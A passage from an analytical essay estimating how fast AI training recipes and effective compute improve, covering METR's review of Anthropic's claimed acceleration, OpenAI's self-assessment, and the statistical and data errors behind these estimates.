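These are not estimates for Anthropic, whose compute growth and earlier rate of progress are not public. The last column is very sensitive to the slope. With Llama 2's slope of 0.20 instead of 0.168, an acceleration of 1.9 times would raise the yearly gain from about 3.5 times to about 41 times. The third column is more robust because it depends mainly on how much of past progress came from compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's assessment, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress to algorithms. With that split, b must rise 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast for capability to improve 1.9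 times as fast.

A gain of 110 times a year is hard to believe, and it is a reason to doubt that AECI growth can be converted to compute in this way at all. A faster rise in b also doesn't have to mean better algorithms, because b collects everything that the compute term leaves out:

- Models may have written longer answers. METR saw what agents spent on sample tasks, so it could examine this, but readers can't.
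- A shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could raise scores while the total grew at its usual pace.
- The newer recipes may have a steeper slope, in which case the extra rise in b would stop if the training runs stopped growing.

METR's statement about compute is still the most valuable part of the public report for anyone studying these curves, because outside estimates of compute for recent closed models are too poor to rule out faster growth in compute. METR had the compute figures, domain by domain, and rejected faster scaling as the explanation for the acceleration as a whole. That doesn't exclude one unusually large run, such as the one outsiders suspect was behind Mythos Preview, since compute can jump once without the trend becoming faster.

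### How much of it is AI

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. With the illustrative numbers above, that share would mean that AI doubled the speed at which recipes improve, and that hiring and other causes increased it by about a third.

METR's summary, as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons to expect less acceleration. Progress has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow enormously. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall progress, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is one input alongside compute for experiments, and algorithms are only part of progress.

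The staff evidence can't close this gap. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual output isn't the same as company-wide progress. In interviews, one researcher reported trying many more ideas because each took less time to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

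After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, in a statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. But it means that the 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole year of faster growth.

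### Direct data that readers cannot check

METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic removed evidence from the roughly 100-page report that METR had submitted. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, so another analyst with the same data might have reached a different figure.

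Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was contributing.

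METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It takes donations and no payment from the companies, although they supply free tokens. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

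METR's assessment still depends on Anthropic, whose employees collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR had eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to evaluate this work. Its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

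The conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 is fairly secure, since public scores also support it. The claim about compute depends on METR's statement alone, which seems good enough for a yes-or-no question that could be answered directly from the data. The 80% share attributed to AI is much less certain, because even the people who saw all the evidence disagreed about it.

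### OpenAI's capability index

OpenAI's self-assessment, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, divides its evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The three outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index measures how good the models are. The frontier score on the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. Epoch's own figure, measured since late 2024, is 14 points a year.

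If OpenAI's index has the same scale as Epoch's, 16.4 points is equivalent to about 61 times more compute a year at the average Llama slope, compared with 33 times for 14 points. OpenAI's report has no section on training compute or the efficiency of its recipes, so it's unclear how much each contributed to this growth. If OpenAI's training compute grew 4.5 times a year, recipes contributed a factor of about 13. If it grew tenfold, they contributed a factor of 6. OpenAI's loss series also lacks information on compute and recipe efficiency.

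The ratio of 16.4 to 14 is about 1.2, far below METR's 1.9. The two ratios aren't comparable because METR measured Anthropic against its own past, while OpenAI's baseline is the leading models of all developers over a period when progress was already fast.

Most of OpenAI's other numbers measure activity. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In its September report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures.

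An OpenAI survey comes closer to an exchange rate between AI help and compute. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. A team that would accept 70% of its compute with agents over 100% without them treats the agents as equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 1.4. This estimate applies to research compute, not final training runs, and is based on stated preferences rather than measured output.

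OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, which helps show who is improving the recipes. Researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The post-training and safety researchers gave the same answer for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the report, but some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

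## Sources of error and the range of effective-compute growth

The internal evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI includes no public figure for how fast training recipes improve, so the table compares outside estimates. The figures for early reasoning models and Davidson's survey are single gains, not yearly rates.

| Estimate | Stage covered | Method | Rate (times a year) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
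| Small LSTMs and transformers (Gundlach's team, revised) | pretraining | experiment, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Loss on fixed texts, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and Besiroglu's team) | pretraining | statistical model | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, or 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| MMLU-Pro scores (Mertens and colleagues) | mostly pretraining | regression | 3.5 | 2.3 to 11 |
| Time horizons (Whitfill's team) | mostly pretraining | statistical model | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
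| Capability scores with Llama slopes (Ho and colleagues) | mostly pretraining | composite score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Capability scores with release date (Ho and colleagues) | mostly pretraining | regression on composite score | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Fixed band of capability (Ho and colleagues) | mostly pretraining | least compute used | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Fixed index score (Scher) | mostly pretraining | least compute used | 16 (median) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
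| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | post-training | not stated | 3 | none |
| Early reasoning models (Ho and Berg) | post-training | fixed score | 10, once | 1 to 100 for one pair of models |
| Davidson's survey | post-training | published comparisons | 5 to 30 per method | none |

The intervals don't all mean the same thing. The one for time horizons is a 95% confidence interval, Scher's is his subjective 80% interval, and 2 to 400 is just the range from the lowest to the highest result across ten capability bands. The MMLU-Pro interval covers only the error in the compute slope.

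They can also change a lot when the data change. In the list of estimates that Ho published through Epoch AI in February 2026, the top of the loss-based interval is 64, ten times higher than in the original paper, because he used an interval calculated from updated data. The central estimate stayed where it was. (Whitfill had also found a bug in that study's code, but it barely affected the numbers.)

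### Ho's estimate of ten times a year

Ho's best guess in that essay was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He believes progress is fast mainly because several different approaches give estimates of several times a year, and he doubts this is a coincidence. He also cites a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gives 2× to 5× a year, figures AI companies have reported for computer vision, and remarks by Dario Amodei.

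Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives no calculation for his guess of 10. It is higher than the central estimates from loss, experiments, time horizons and MMLU-Pro, presumably because those capture little of the progress in post-training. The only yearly figure he found for post-training is the 3 in Anthropic's policy. Multiplying it by the loss-based 2.7 gives about 8, so his guess is reasonable, but Anthropic calls the 3 an informal estimate and publishes no support for it.

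The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than Ho suggests. Scher's estimate and the three from capability scores all use Epoch AI's compute figures. Whitfill's team took its slope partly from Llama 3.1, one of the three families behind the capability-score estimate. If those compute figures or the Llama 3.1 models are misleading, several rows of the table are wrong together.

Forecasts of runaway AI research depend heavily on whether efficiency improves threefold or tenfold a year. They use a parameter called the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if the parameter is above 1. Existing estimates range from below 1 to above 1 and assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. For the same growth in effort, a tenfold rate would multiply the parameter by ln 10 / ln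 3, or about 2.1. Ho thinks the correction for scale dependence lowers it again.

### A small slope inside an exponential

The largest error in the capability-score method comes from the compute slope k. If frontier capability rises by g units a year, then:

yearly growth in effective compute = e^(g/k)

Ho and colleagues estimate g at 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their slopes run from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.22 for all models together, and average 0.168 across the three Llama families. The table shows the factor by which effective compute grows in a year for each combination.

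| Slope k | g = 0.45 | g = 0.55 | g = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.168 | 15 | 26 | 54 |
| 0.12 | 43 | 98 | 266 |

With the slope k fixed at 0.168, the interval on g implies that effective compute grows 15 to 54 times a year. With g fixed at 0.55, the choice of k gives a range of 12 to 98 times a year. Varying both gives a range of 8 to 266 times a year.

A small error in k has a large effect on the growth estimate because k is in the exponent. At the central values the exponent is 0.55/0.168, or 3.27, which gives growth of 26 times a year. If k is 10% lower, the exponent is 11% higher, at 3.64, and the growth is 38 times a year. The effect is larger for higher growth estimates. If effective compute grew only twofold a year, the same 10% error would change the result from 2 to 2.16.

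The slope, k, is also small, so a minor absolute error is a large fraction of it. An error of 0.05 in either direction makes k 0.218 or 0.118, which gives effective-compute growth of 12 or 106 times a year. Lowering k changes the growth estimate more than raising it by the same amount, so the range always extends further on the high side.

If the errors in g and k are independent, and the error in k is estimated from the scatter among the three Llama slopes, the combined interval for effective-compute growth is roughly 9 to 80 times a year. Three slopes are too few to measure scatter well, so the true interval is probably wider.

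The slope for all models together has a much narrower interval, 0.19 to 0.24, which would put growth between 10 and 18 times a year. But the correlation between compute and release date biases that slope upwards, and the interval measures only how precisely the line fits.

### Errors in compute figures

Epoch AI gives each compute figure in its database a confidence rating that corresponds to a 90% interval. The interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" figure, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Small gaps in the documentation can cause large errors. MedBERT's developers reported training it for one week on one V100 chip, but did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, so its training compute is uncertain by a factor of four.

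At k = 0.168, a threefold error in a model's compute shifts its efficiency offset by 0.18 units. A tenfold error shifts it by 0.39 units, and a 31-fold error by 0.58, which is more than the frontier gains in a year.

Compute errors that affect every model equally don't change the slope or the yearly rise in the offset. If every compute figure were half the true value, every point on the plot would move left by the same distance. An error that grows over time, however, biases the measured efficiency gain. If databases counted all the compute of 2023 models but only half that of 2026 models, because they missed reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the measured gain would be too high by a factor of 2 over three years, or about 1.26 a year.

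Random errors also bias the result, because they flatten a fitted line:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true log compute across models, and E is the variance of the errors in it. Suppose true compute varies across the sample with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If all the compute figures were "confident", the measured slope would be 8% too low, and a true growth of 26 times a year would be estimated as 35. If they were all "likely", the slope would be 27% too low, and the estimate would be nearly 90. This bias mostly doesn't affect the Llama slopes, because Meta publishes parameter and token counts, but it does affect regressions over many developers.

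No training compute figure exists for many leading closed models. Epoch AI gives none for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it can't estimate their training compute from benchmark scores because part of each score comes from inference compute. Even for ordinary models, such estimates get worse with time, because better training recipes make newer models look as if they used more compute than they did. Epoch declined to estimate a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. In July 2026, it still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

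The missing compute figures probably make the estimate of sixfold a year too low. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, giving o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. These models raise g, but any without a compute figure have no efficiency offset and can't contribute to the trend in b. The estimate of how much methods improved therefore probably leaves out the models that gained most from new methods.

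### Which models count, and how they are tested

Researchers can use only models that somebody released and tested. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models, and slightly more than half of their sample meets Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model. Small models get attention mainly when they are unusually good for their size, so samples like this contain too many efficient ones, which flattens the slope and makes progress look faster. Developers may also withhold large models that disappoint, which makes large runs look more productive than they are. That steepens the slope and makes progress look slower. Nobody has measured either effect.

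Changing the rule for including models seems to matter little. When Ho and colleagues accepted models with fewer than four benchmark results, the capability scores stayed similar, though more of them were implausibly high or low.

Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where recent training methods help most. The measured rate is therefore likely too high for other kinds of work.

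Test conditions also differ, because many of the scores come from outside sources that don't use the same prompts or software for every model. Where a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the best. That favours models tested under many settings, which are probably the newer and more popular ones. A gain of 0.1 units from a better setting is equivalent to 1.8 times more compute. If only the newest models had that advantage, it would raise the estimated growth by a factor of about 1.27 a year over two and a half years. Using each reasoning model's highest effort setting inflates the rate in the same way.

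Mertens and colleagues had similar trouble combining sources. Some of the MMLU-Pro scores they added for large models came from the developers, who have an incentive to report a flattering setup. Inflated scores for large models would steepen the slope and make shared progress look smaller. In their mathematics data, the leaderboard models saw four worked examples before each question, while the 11 models they added from Epoch AI saw none. This mismatch probably has the opposite effect, but 11 models can't have much affected a regression on 785 models.

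### Leaked questions, tuned models and faulty tests

When benchmark questions and answers leak into training data, they favour newer models and make progress look faster than it is. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't have trained on MATH, a benchmark from 2021, but any model trained after MATH's release may have trained on copies from the web. Nobody knows how large this effect is for the benchmarks in these studies.

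The only measurement of tuning is the gap of 0.12 units that Ho and colleagues found between benchmarks that laboratories advertise and other benchmarks. They compared 9 advertised benchmarks with 10 others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. Random splits of these benchmarks gave a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

If the whole 0.12 built up over two and a half years, removing it would lower g from 0.55 to 0.50 and growth in effective compute from 26-fold to 20-fold a year. The correction could be smaller, because the index mixes both kinds of benchmark. It could also be larger, because the test detects only a difference between the two groups and would miss inflation common to both, which might occur if a developer trains on many exam-style questions.

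Some forecasters have explicitly adjusted for tuning. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of advanced AI by comparing training compute with the computation done by biological brains, lowered her estimate of software progress partly for this reason, and Tom Davidson made a similar argument. The blogger Scott Alexander has since pointed out that underestimating software progress may have made Cotra's original median date, around 2050, more than a decade too late. Correcting for tuning is right in principle, but overcorrecting can also distort forecasts.

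Faulty questions bias the growth estimate downwards because they make the best models look weaker than they are. If they cap a test at 95%, a model that scores 90% has log-odds of 2.9 relative to the real ceiling, but the usual formula gives 2.2. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the difference of 0.7 corresponds to about 3 ECI points, or 2.3 times more compute. Older models, which score in the middle of the range, lose much less. In a composite of about 40 benchmarks, one faulty test has little effect, but several might matter.

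The newest tests cause an error in the other direction. The fit probably overestimates their difficulty, so the first models to do well on them receive capability scores that are too high.

### Physical compute as a check

Growth in training compute is easier to measure than growth in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Across AI models of all kinds, it has grown by a factor of 4.4 per year since 2010.

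The yearly growth factor for effective compute is the growth factor for training compute multiplied by the factor by which training recipes improve. If frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year and training compute grows fivefold a year, the slope of capability against effective compute depends on how fast recipes are assumed to improve.

| Recipe improvement (times a year) | Effective-compute growth (times a year) | Slope k required |
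|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (experiments) | 10.5 | 0.23 |
| 2.7 (loss) | 13.5 | 0.21 |
| 3.5 (MMLU-Pro, time horizons) | 17.5 | 0.19 |
| 6 (capability scores) | 30 | 0.16 |
| 10 (Ho's guess) | 50 | 0.14 |
| 20 (Scher's guess) | 100 | 0.12 |
| 50 (top of Ho's interval) | 250 | 0.10 |

The three Llama families have slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, so recipe rates from about 3x to 20x a year are consistent with the measured growth of compute. A rate of 50x would require a slope below 0.12. Uncertainty in physical compute hardly matters. If compute grew 4x or 6x a year instead of 5x, the slope required for a recipe rate of 6x would be 0.17 or 0.15, respectively.

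The rates from experiments and from loss require slopes above 0.20, but they leave out post-training, so they don't contradict the others. At the average slope, effective compute grows 26-fold a year, and dividing by 5 leaves a factor of 5.3 for recipes. If pretraining methods improved 2.1- to 2.7-fold a year, post-training would have to supply another factor of 2 to 2.5, which is close to the 3 in Anthropic's policy. For the rate from experiments, that remaining factor would also include better data. Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, so it needn't fit this calculation.

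However, the fivefold growth describes the models with the most training compute, which aren't always the most capable ones. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Threefold growth over that period is 1.55 times a year. If that figure is right for the models that set capability records, recipes must have improved by a factor of about 17 a year at the average slope, 8 at a slope of 0.22 and 63 at a slope of 0.12. Ho and colleagues' numbers imply that compute grew 4.5 times a year, but they cover only models whose compute is known.

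Compute probably grew by a factor of between 1.55 and 5 a year, so the recipe rate at the frontier is likely higher than 6. At the average slope, Ho's guess of 10 corresponds to compute growing 2.6 times a year. Some of that progress would come from uncounted inference compute, so the guess is better supported as a rate of improvement in benchmark scores per unit of training compute than as a rate of invention.

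### What more data would fix

The intervals on g and k both reflect ordinary sampling error, so more frontier releases would narrow the interval on g, and more model families with published compute would narrow the one on k. Ho and colleagues estimated k from 12 models, so even a few new families trained on a single recipe would help a lot. Accurate token and parameter counts for closed models would remove the errors in compute and fill the gaps among the record-holders.

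Errors from wrong assumptions are harder to fix. Adding release date to the regression on capability scores raises the estimated recipe rate from 2.7× a year (interval 1.1 to 6.5) to 20× (7 to 40). The intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same dataset. Each is valid only if its equation is right. Adding more models in which compute and date rise together would narrow both intervals without bringing them closer.

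More data also won't help if the lines relating score to compute aren't parallel for old and new training recipes. In that case the gain from a new recipe depends on scale, so no single number describes it, and a larger sample would only make the estimate more precise. Nor can more data make one score describe several different skills, or settle whether a student model's compute should include its teacher's.

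Even the more stable estimates have components that depend on technical choices. Ho reports that the loss-based study attributed most gains to more efficient use of data, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes pointed to more efficient use of parameters instead. The overall efficiency rate was much more stable.

Ho recommends repeating the comparison of old and new recipes with far more compute, and measuring progress in post-training directly. These experiments would test whether the lines are parallel, as the method assumes, which a larger database of released models can't do. Hans Gundlach, who led the LSTM and transformer experiments, told Ho that his team kept its runs small because it was short of compute.
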